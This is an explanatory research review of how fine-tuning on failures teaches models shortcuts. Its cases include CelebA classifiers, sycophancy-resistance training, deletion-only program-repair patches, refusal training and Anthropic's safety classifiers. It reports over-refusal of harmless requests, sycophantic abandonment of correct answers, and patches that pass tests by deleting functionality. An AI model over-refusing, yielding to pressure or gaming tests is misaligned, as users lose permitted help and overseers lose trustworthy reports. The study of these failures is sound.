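The failures of a hair-colour classifier can share both a label and a feature. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to tell blond people from everyone else in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 15% of the people in the training images are blond, and blond men make up only 0.9% of all the images. An ordinary model correctly classified 99.3% of non-blond men, 95.1% of non-blond women and 89.1% of blond women, but only 47.2% of blond men.

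If a developer repaired this model using only the blond men it had misclassified, every example would be a man labeled "blond", so the rule "man means blond" would fit them all. Training on all the original data, with extra weight on the failures, is safer because the data includes many men who aren't blond, but a large enough weight on the failures can outweigh those counterexamples. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that non-blond men make up a little over 40% of the training images. If each blond man counts 50 times, blond men carry a total weight equal to about 45% of the original data. A model that used only a person's sex would then do slightly better by labeling every man blond.

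Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, first trains a model briefly and collects all its errors on the training data. It then trains a final model on the full data, counting each of those errors many times. On CelebA, they used a weight of 50 for all the errors, not only those on blond men.

About 86% of the people in the CelebA error set were blond, so the set leaned heavily towards one label. About 76% of the errors were blond women, 9% were blond men, and nearly all the rest were non-blond men (these shares follow from the rates that Liu and colleagues report). Since the men were more often non-blond than blond, the set as a whole didn't favour the rule "man means blond".

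| CelebA model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The repaired model got at least 81.1% of every group right, including non-blond men, so it hadn't learned that men are blond. But its lower average accuracy suggests that the repair made it more likely to answer "blond". If blond people are about as common in the test images as in training, errors on them account for at most 2.8 of the 12 percentage points of error. At least 9.2 points must then come from non-blond people whom the model called blond, which is about 11% of all non-blond people. The ordinary model made that mistake on about 3% of them.

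Group DRO, which trains for the best result on the worst group, did better on both measures, so recognising blond men doesn't require a shift this large. But unlike Just Train Twice, it needs a group label for every training image.

Liu and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of giving extra weight to all blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that contradict the usual association between sex and hair colour. Accuracy was 57.2% on the worst group and 93.4% on average. Removing either these two groups or the other two from the error set also lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers didn't retune the weight afterwards, which might account for some of the drop.

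Their results on online comments are closer to the filter example, because the failures mostly shared the label "toxic". Toxic comments that mentioned a demographic group appeared in the error set about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, while harmless comments that mentioned one appeared less than a tenth as often. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.1%. But Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as group DRO, which scored 69.9%. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also cites work in which balancing the classes improved results for neglected groups. Some of the improvement on comments could therefore come from the model labelling more comments "toxic", not from better distinguishing toxic uses of demographic terms from harmless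 ones.

Finding a good setting also required knowing which feature to check, which for CelebA was sex. When Liu and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 40.6%, lower than with ordinary training. When they used group labels to choose the settings, only 993 labelled validation images were enough to reach 82.2%.

Balancing the feature in a small repair set may not remove a shortcut the model already has. Wong describes an age classifier trained on CelebA, where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. After fine-tuning on a small, perfectly balanced set, the classifier was still biased, though less so when fine-tuning updated the whole network rather than just the last layer. Removing the bias completely required a larger balanced set.

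### How one repair creates the next bug

Developers often don't know in advance which feature a repair will depend on, so AdaTest, the process described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), searches for new failures after every repair. A language model proposes test inputs similar to earlier ones, and AdaTest scores the target model on them. A person reviews the most promising failures and keeps the valid ones. The target model is fine-tuned on these, and the search starts again.

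One sentiment classifier marked neutral statements about immigrants as negative, including "I am an undocumented new hire". Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a model on tests that corrected this. The new model often answered "neutral" even when a sentence about immigration was strongly positive or negative, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". All the corrections concerned immigration and none had a negative label, so the model could fit them using the topic alone. Another round of tests found the negative sentences, and after fine-tuning on both kinds, the model handled both correctly.

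A similar problem arose with a model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. The repair examples paired questions such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", which mean the same thing. Some pairs put "less" first to keep the model from relying on word order. The fine-tuned model still learned to respond to the pattern of comparison regardless of what was being compared. It began to treat "more X" and "more [the opposite of X]" as duplicates, along with unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American".

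Ribeiro and Lundberg compared several rounds of this process (AdaTest) with a single round of repair on examples from fixed templates. In both cases, half the fine-tuning data came from the original training set. After repairs to six topics, the duplicate-question models' accuracy on ordinary validation data fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0% with templates and 91.1% with AdaTest. On PAWS, a challenging set of question pairs from outside the training data, accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.9% with templates but rose to 53.8% with AdaTest. Including original training data kept validation accuracy high but did not prevent the template repairs from lowering accuracy on PAWS.

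The AdaTest examples were also more varied in wording, which may explain part of the difference. But models trained only on examples from AdaTest's first round also tended to start failing on other topics, so the later rounds probably mattered too.

A company team had the same experience with a model that looks for tasks in emails and meeting notes. The model missed tasks in the passive voice, like "the experiment will be run next week". Fixing those misses made it flag plain descriptions, like "the event will be attended by the dean". The team found that error in the next round of tests and fixed it. But a team can only correct the shortcuts that its tests reveal. Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when failures became hard to find, and they acknowledge that their repairs may have introduced bugs that their tests missed.

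### Repairing a subpopulation without tying it to a label

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) brought adaptive testing to images. A user describes a group of images in words, and the system retrieves matching images for the user to label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeFix* that fine-tuning on the failures found this way can make a model worse on images it used to handle well, although they don't compare the two methods experimentally.

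SafeFix looks for attributes that are rare in the data and linked to below-average accuracy. For a classifier that detected lipstick in CelebA images, these included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Xu and colleagues used an image generator to edit the rare attributes into ordinary training images, instead of adding only failures, and kept the original labels. A second model discarded edits that hadn't worked or had changed the correct label. They then retrained the classifier on the original and edited images.

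The ordinary images include people with and without lipstick, so the edited ones do too. Red hair therefore appears with both labels, which fills both cells in the top row of the two-by-two table and leaves little reason to link red hair to one answer.

Xu and colleagues measured some effects outside the groups they targeted. With 1,000 edited images, overall accuracy for one type of network rose from 90.7% to 91.7%, and the number of failing groups fell from ten to four. On a ten-class set of object photographs, they targeted pink objects and fabric textures. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric, but stayed the same on images with rocks in the background, which they hadn't targeted. The number of failing groups in this set fell from 13 to seven.

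These measurements only partly support their claim that the repairs introduce no new bugs. Their definition of a failing group requires the group to be rare, so damage to a common group could lower overall accuracy without increasing the count of failing groups. They also used the same validation images to find the failing groups and measure the improvement, which may make the repair look better than it would on new images.

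They also did not count broken cases, meaning images that were classified correctly before and incorrectly afterward. With 10,000 edited images, the number of red-haired people classified correctly rose from 559 to 567 out of 621. That could mean eight cases were fixed and none broken, or 30 were fixed and 22 broken.

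## Why does a degenerate fix look successful?

A constant fix also does well on failures that developers hold back for testing, and the usual statistics can make that result look very reliable. If a filter that flags everything catches all 100 test threats that the original model missed, we can be 95% confident that it catches more than 97% of such threats. With a perfect score on 1,000 test threats, the bound rises to 99.7%. Both figures are correct, but they apply only to harmful messages.

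The worse repair can even score higher on new failures. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, larger retained sets lowered accuracy on unseen attacks, but removing the retained set reduced general accuracy to almost zero.

### The scores of a filter that flags everything

In the earlier example, 10% of the thousand messages were harmful. A filter that flags every message has a recall of 100%, since recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 10%, and so is its accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of its accuracy on harmful messages (100%) and on harmless ones (0%).

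Suppose the developers test the same filter on 900 missed threats and 100 harmless messages that the old filter passed. The table also gives F1, a common measure of classifier performance equal to the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Score of a filter that flags everything | Ordinary messages, 10% harmful | Test set with 90% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 10% | 90% |
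| F1 | 18% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The old filter got only the 100 harmless messages in the second set right, so accuracy on that set rises from 10% to 90%. On the thousand ordinary messages, accuracy falls from 96.4% to 10%. If a share $\pi$ of the test messages is harmful, a filter that flags everything has an accuracy of $\pi$, a precision of $\pi$ and an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. The mix of test messages therefore determines all three scores. A team that has just spent weeks collecting failures will have plenty of them, so a test set like the second one is plausible.

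Balanced accuracy is 50% for any constant answer, whatever the mix of labels. But it needs examples of both labels, so it can't be computed on a test set that contains only misses, and a partial shift may not lower it. In the earlier example, the old filter has a balanced accuracy of 90.9%. Raising the bias by 0.5 increases this to 93.3%. Raising the bias by 1.0 leaves balanced accuracy at 90.9%, even though false alarms rise from 20 to 143.

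This happens because balanced accuracy gives each harmful message the same weight as nine harmless ones. If a missed threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the shift of 0.5 is an improvement. But the developers could have achieved the same shift by lowering the filter's threshold instead of fine-tuning.

### A language model trained only to resist

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it or just asks whether they are sure. Researchers call this sycophancy. An obvious repair set consists of conversations in which the model wrongly gave in. The answers to the questions vary, but the right response to the user is always to keep the original answer.

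In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal measured what such training does. They had two small language models debate trivia questions, with instructions to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and to hold firm or give way. At each turn they generated several alternative replies and continued the conversation from each, for up to four turns. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. When two alternatives gave different answers, the one with more points became the preferred reply in a training pair.

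They then fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, and afterwards on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The resist-only version was trained on pairs in which the better reply rejected a wrong answer, the accept-only version on pairs in which the better reply adopted a right one, and the balanced version on both kinds.

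The first test measured how often an adversary could talk a model into a false answer over several rounds. In the second, the model answered trivia questions and was challenged after each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" In the third, the model was tempted to give up a correct answer in half of the conversations and was offered a valid correction of a wrong one in the other half. The table gives averages over three training runs for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model.

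| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before / after "Are you sure?" | Kept correct answers | Accepted valid corrections | Overall on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.8% | 73.1% / 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% / 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% / 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% / 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

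The resist-only version did best on misinformation, the behaviour it was meant to fix. But its accuracy was already down to 43.9% before anyone challenged it, because some runs had learned to refuse to answer the questions at all. Those runs gave no answers that a challenge could change, so the version appeared to withstand the challenge, losing 0.4 points of accuracy where the original model lost 33.

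The balanced data show a failure that the first two tests miss. The resist-only version accepted only 13.7% of valid corrections. A model that always kept its answer would score 50% on this test, because it would get one half entirely right and the other half entirely wrong. The resist-only version scored 32.2% and kept correct answers no more often than the original model, probably because it refused to answer in some runs.

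The smaller models in the study came closer to never changing their answers. After resist-only training, Mistral-7B kept 64.7% of its correct answers, up from 25.3%, but accepted only 22.4% of valid corrections, down from 65.6%. Llama-3.1-8B kept 54.7% of its correct answers, up from 27.1%, and accepted 19.4% of valid corrections, down from 59.2%. Overall accuracy fell for both models.

Holding out data wouldn't have prevented this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its performance on validation data. For the resist-only models, these data contained only cases in which resisting was right, so the selection didn't penalise a model for rejecting everything.

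The three runs of the resist-only 70B model differed widely. Their misinformation rate averaged 15.1%, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. On one question set, the average was 22.5% and the standard deviation 37.1 points, which is only possible if one run adopted misinformation about 65% of the time and the other two almost never did. Accuracy before the challenge had a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so at least one run must have scored below 28%. With three runs per version, the exact averages mean little. The loss of valid corrections is better supported, since it appears in all three models and is large compared with the spread across runs.

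Balanced training seems to have taught the models a behavior that depends on the input. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the balanced 8B model would switch answers, and the only significant predictors were the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. These alone predicted 96% of its decisions. The model switched when the alternative was plausible and its own answer wasn't.

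### Later tests of overcorrection

Later studies have found similar overcorrection in several models besides Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, which are now old. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on synthetic examples of disagreement with users' false claims. The training raised accuracy on questions containing such claims by 10 to 16 points. The researchers then had a simulated user tentatively suggest the correct answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. The fine-tuned models accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these correct suggestions.

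Beigi and colleagues don't report how many suggestions the original models accepted, so the size of the drop is unknown. Models only prompted to think step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2% of suggestions but remained highly sycophantic. With the researchers' own method, which rewards each reasoning step that makes the correct answer more certain, models accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, and sycophancy fell more than it did with fine-tuning.

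Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how models responded to pressure and to evidence before and after training. In their terms, a model yields when it drops a correct answer because a user prefers a wrong one, and updates when it corrects a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. They used DPO to train four open models to resist pressure, follow evidence, or do both.

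The clearest damage occurred in Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset. Training the model only to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim. Training it both to resist pressure and to update on evidence reduced yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved updating. This joint training worked less well on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, whose updating from reference notes fell by 24.3 points on the same dataset.

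The training doesn't always do damage. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced yielding by 41.9 points and improved updating by about 10. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off on three of four datasets for each of the three models that learned to resist, but some of these trade-offs were small. In one, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3 points when the evidence came as the user's claim and none when it came as a reference note. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, yielded more often afterward on all four datasets, so the training failed even on the score it targeted.

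Yielding and updating may be hard to separate because, as Ma and colleagues found, the neurons and attention heads a model uses for each overlap substantially. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) suppressed that machinery directly by adding a fixed vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a technique called steering, and challenged the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. At one setting, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

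Accuracy stayed the same, and Lee's formula for the effect of a challenge explains why:

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers the model corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons. With an accuracy of about 66%, roughly what this model scored in Lee's other runs, a challenge adds about 0.7 points before steering and 0.5 after it. Steering had removed nearly all the model's reconsidering, good and bad, and the two had almost cancelled out to begin with.

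Lee also cautions against generalising from this experiment, because the steered model had to answer immediately. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones without any steering. In that setting, the internal signals that separated corrected answers from uncorrected ones no longer helped to predict which right answers it would abandon, so a repair might be able to target correction without also targeting abandonment. Lee didn't test steering with such long replies on this model.

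A model can also get a perfect score without any repair if it has to answer immediately. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when Lee tested it this way, but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could write full-length replies. All the models in these three later studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the studies don't show how strongly the much larger models now in use would overcorrect.

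### Patches that only delete code

Software engineers found a similar problem in systems that repair programs automatically. These systems try many small edits to a faulty program and accept one if the program then passes its tests. At least one test triggers the bug, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the results of three such systems. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Many of its patches didn't give the right output even on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were "plausible", meaning they gave the right output on every test input. Of those 110, 104 had the same effect as deleting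 one piece of code or making the program leave a function or stop early.

They then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali ranks a program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug and takes the top 500. It tries forcing each condition to be always true or always false, then inserting an early return, then deleting the statement. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each bug.

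| System | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 104 of 110 | 18 of 105 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 37 of 44 | 10 of 24 | 2 |
| AE | 22 of 27 | 27 of 105 | 3 |
| Kali | All, by design | 27 of 105 | 3 |

Kali, which only deletes code, did at least as well as systems that could also add it, so passing the tests was no evidence that those systems had done more than delete code. Likewise, if a filter that flags every input matches a repaired filter's score on a test, that score is no evidence of a real repair.

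The deletions passed because few tests covered the code around the bug. Often the only test that used a faulty feature was the one that triggered the fault, so removing the feature made every test pass. In libtiff, an image library, the patches removed a faulty check against oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run their own code.

*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) reports similar results for jKali, a version of Kali for Java. jKali patched 52 software builds, two of them correctly. For 24 builds, the patch passed because the test suite didn't check the program's behaviour closely enough. In one of these, jKali deleted the line that attached the headers to a web request, and the test still passed because it checked only the response's status code.

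A deletion patch is closer to a shared-feature shortcut than to a constant fix. It has to pass the tests for everything else the program does, so the damage is limited to the poorly tested feature. Deletion is also sometimes the right fix. Two of Kali's three correct patches delete the same statement that the program's developers deleted to fix the bug. Even the incorrect patches can be useful, because engineers can read them and many change the same line that the developers changed. Fine-tuning alters millions of weights at once and gives engineers no similar clue about where the fault is.

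The two fields also differ in what better tests achieve. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stricter tests that caught its earlier wrong patches. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, and found none after two more tests ruled those out. One likely reason is that GenProg could produce few correct patches. A later system searched a space of edits that contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. Neural networks are less restricted, and when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues added conversations in which the model should change its mind, the 70B model became better than the original at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections.

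## Does this happen when language models are trained to refuse or abstain?

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The prompts may ask about theft, poison or fraud, but the right response is always a refusal, usually in nearly the same words. Refusal training is therefore a one-label repair, and the expected damage is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests too.

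A language model writes a reply one token at a time, so its cross-entropy loss adds up over the tokens of the correct reply:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the reply's token number $t$. If every reply in the set is the same sentence, the model can bring all these terms close to zero without using $x$.

Developers rarely train on refusals alone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows a common recipe that mixes 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful prompts and their refusals. The ordinary instructions serve as a retained set, so refusing everything would give a high loss. But they may look so different from the harmful prompts that the model can distinguish the two using features other than harmfulness.

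### Harmful requests with the harm removed

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Xue and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They call what is left a refusal trigger, meaning harmless wording that the trained model has learned to associate with refusing.

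The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. It refused 3.6% of the close rewrites before fine-tuning and 100% after fine-tuning on harmful prompts only. The fine-tuned model also refused 96.4% of much looser rewrites, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. When the training also included harmless examples, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the harmful ones, the model still refused 71.4% of the close rewrites and 45.4% of the loose ones.

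They then compared two sets of harmless examples. One contained about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The other contained only 248 prompts, which they made by rewriting the harmful training prompts in the same way. The table gives results for the altered Llama 3. An attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse a harmful prompt.

| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
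|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: harmless requests on risky subjects (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: hard harmless prompts that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
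| Attack success: JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Attack success: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

Both kinds of score depend on whether a response contains a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model that answers every prompt with a stock refusal therefore gets a perfect safety score, an attack success rate of 0%. The model trained with general instructions comes close to refusing everything. It has the lowest attack success rates in the table, and it refuses over 95% of harmless prompts on four of the five tests.

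The matched prompts worked much better, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Refusals for this model rose on all five tests compared with before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that level. Phrase matching also misjudges some replies, such as one that apologises and then helps, but these errors could hardly explain a fall from 95.8% to 1.0%.

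The model may have learned to answer prompts that resemble Alpaca and refuse the rest, though Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It would fit the lower refusal rate on Koala, which they describe as partly drawn from Alpaca. It would also explain why 248 matched prompts worked better than 22,000 general ones, because matched prompts have the same style as the harmful ones and differ mainly in harm. Refusal triggers don't obviously explain why the model refused maths problems, which share little wording with requests to steal documents. A constant fix doesn't quite fit either, since the model still answered over 40% of the everyday requests.

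How closely the harmless training prompts matched the originals mattered a great deal. When the prompts were looser rewrites, which could drop one person, object or action from the original, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with Alpaca.

Refusal training doesn't always make a model collapse on maths. A second model, Qwen2.5, refused 30.4% of the maths problems after the same training with general instructions. Xue and colleagues also trained the altered Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for avoiding harmful replies instead of giving it a fixed text to copy. It then refused no maths problems, but still refused 98.5% of the hard harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues report much less over-refusal from a similar mix of Alpaca instructions and refusals, though refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful exceeded 20%. The two studies weighted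 their examples differently, which may explain part of this gap.

### Training on a model's own safety failures

The harmful prompts in these experiments came from existing collections, and the model hadn't necessarily failed on each of them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) built a repair set from prompts that each model had failed on. They gave two Llama models 5,000 harmful prompts framed as role play or hypotheticals, collected 64 replies to each, and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was harmful. They kept the prompts that had produced both harmful and safe replies, about 2,400 for each model. They then fine-tuned each model on the half of its prompts where it had failed most often, using one of its own safe replies as the correct answer.

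| Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded, 8B / 3B | Refused harmless prompts that look like attacks, 8B / 3B | Refused plain harmless prompts, 8B / 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 20–22% / 14–22% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% / 11.8% | 28–32% / 18–28% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Own failures only | 2.1% / 1.1% | 80–84% / 90–94% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Own failures and harmless look-alikes, 1:1 | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49–51% / 66–72% | 14.3% / 19.0% |

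The repair worked on its target but also made both models refuse more plain harmless prompts. Refusals of these prompts rose by 27.5 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 50 points on the 3-billion-parameter one, so at least that share of them became broken cases. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary prompts barely changed the refusal rate, so training on the failures must have caused the increase.

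The pattern looks like a mixture of a constant fix and a shared-feature shortcut. Refusals rose everywhere, but they rose most on harmless prompts written in the form of an attack. Adding one of these harmless prompts to the training data for each failure partly reversed the increase on both these prompts and plain ones, even though no plain prompts were added.

Gupta and colleagues detected refusals with a trained classifier, so the result doesn't depend on a list of phrases. They used the official Llama models, not altered ones. But both models are small and two years old, and the experiment can't show how much a larger model would overreact.

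Lu and colleagues offer a reason why refusals spread. Training on a harmful prompt $x$ raises the probability of a refusal for another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to a similarity between the two:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

Here $K$ is large when the two prompts would push the model's weights in similar directions. In logistic regression, $K$ is the factor $1 + x \cdot x_i$ from the single training step worked out earlier. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ throughout training on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. $K$ between the harmful prompts and the harmless look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed, so fine-tuning on refusals didn't teach the model to separate them.

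They also tracked the probability of a refusal for one ordinary prompt, a request to describe how a hurricane forms. It reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training, although the training data contained 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal. This resembles the early move towards a constant answer that Rubruck and colleagues found in other networks, but a single prompt is weak evidence. A 10% probability doesn't mean the model refused, since the most likely reply could still be a normal answer.

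They propose training the model to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently before refusal training, and they report less over-refusal with about the same safety. However, the 250 look-alikes used in this first stage come from XSTest, which is also one of their tests, so the result on that test is weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts.

### Leaving out the refusal sentence

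If over-refusal arises because the correct reply is always the same, training on replies that depend on the prompt should reduce it. An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) can test this. The paper splits each refusal in a training set into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Rationale-only training drops the stock sentence.

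They fine-tuned four models that had no earlier instruction training, each time on 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Only the replies to the harmful prompts changed between training runs. Another language model then judged whether each reply complied with the request. Searching for refusal phrases would have counted a reply that only explains why a request is dangerous as compliance, because such a reply contains no refusal phrase. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied.

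| Reply to harmful prompts in training | Harmless look-alikes, XSTest / OKTest | Harmful prompts, AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then rationale | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| Rationale, then stock sentence | 60% / 54% | 2% / 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66% / 60% | 3% / 2% |
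| Rationale only, naming the request | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% / 46% | 2% / 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then rationale | 55% / 55% | 2% / 2% |

Dropping the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 32 points on one test and 19 on the other. Compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6% on one test and stayed at 2% on the other. Mistral-7B's compliance also rose, by 26 and 22 points on the harmless prompts and by 3 and 6 points on the harmful ones.

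In other rows, rationales that named the request led to fewer false refusals than rationales that referred to "this kind of behavior", which depend less on the prompt. A friendly opening with no refusal in it, "Thank you for asking!", did almost as much damage as the stock refusal. It appeared only in replies to harmful prompts, so the model could learn to produce it whatever the prompt, and once it had, the rationale followed.

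This explanation needs refining, however, because adding a rationale after the stock sentence didn't help. No constant reply could match these longer replies, since the rationales vary with the prompt, yet the model refused slightly more look-alikes than after training on the stock sentence alone. Variation seems to matter at the beginning of the reply. The model generates its first words before the rationale, and if those words are always the same, it can learn them without using the prompt. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the reply removed much of the damage.

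Varying the refusal across 15 sentences raised compliance with look-alikes by 16 and 14 points, which doesn't fit this explanation as well. The sentences differed in tone and wording, but presumably a prompt's subject didn't decide which one it got. Reading the prompt therefore wouldn't help the model predict the sentence, so the variation should have made no difference.

One possible reason is that Kim and Kim had the models always choose the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives refusals a total probability of 60% and normal answers 40%. If all refusals begin with the same word, the model refuses. If they are spread evenly over 15 different openings, each has only 4%, and the model can give a normal answer even though the total probability of refusals is still 60%. Kim and Kim didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, part of the benefit comes from how the model picks its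 words, not from better judgement of the request.

Leaving out the stock sentence also helped without any training. When Kim and Kim put a few example conversations into the prompt of an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model complied with 81% and 84% of look-alikes if the safety examples gave only rationales, and with 52% and 65% if they began with the stock sentence. No weights changed, so the minimum of a training loss can't explain this difference. The model may copy a repeated opening whenever a prompt resembles the examples.

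Kim and Kim also tested whether specific words could become cues for refusal. In five versions of the training set, they added the stock sentence only to replies whose prompt contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". About 51 of the 256 prompts contained the chosen word. They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word. Tying the sentence to "shoot" reduced compliance with harmless "shoot" questions from 88% to 72%, and tying it to "steal" reduced compliance with harmless "steal" questions from 64% to 52%. Slang in missed threats could produce the same kind of shared-feature shortcut.

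The evidence is weak for two of the five words. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is three questions. Compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the sentence was tied to any of the other words, so most of that drop can't come from the word "money".

### Filters in front of Claude

Anthropic places separate safety classifiers in front of its Claude models to block requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions. A list of rules, called a constitution, sets out forbidden and permitted subjects, and a language model writes training examples for each. The permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications.

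The first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, but its safety results looked excellent. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

The training data also contained harmless examples, so this wasn't a one-label repair. Sharma and colleagues attribute the refusals to a design and thresholds that prioritized robustness. A filter can therefore over-block heavily even when its training data has both labels.

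For the improved versions, they greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, added more varied training data and reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on a collection of long user conversations. They made all these changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

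| Version | Subject | Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% |
| Improved version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% |
| Final version of 2025 | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
| Successor of 2026 | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% |

The improved version also blocked more of the testers' old attacks than the prototype did, so its lower refusal rate came with no measured loss of safety. The comparison somewhat favours the improved version, because the testers had designed those attacks against the prototype.

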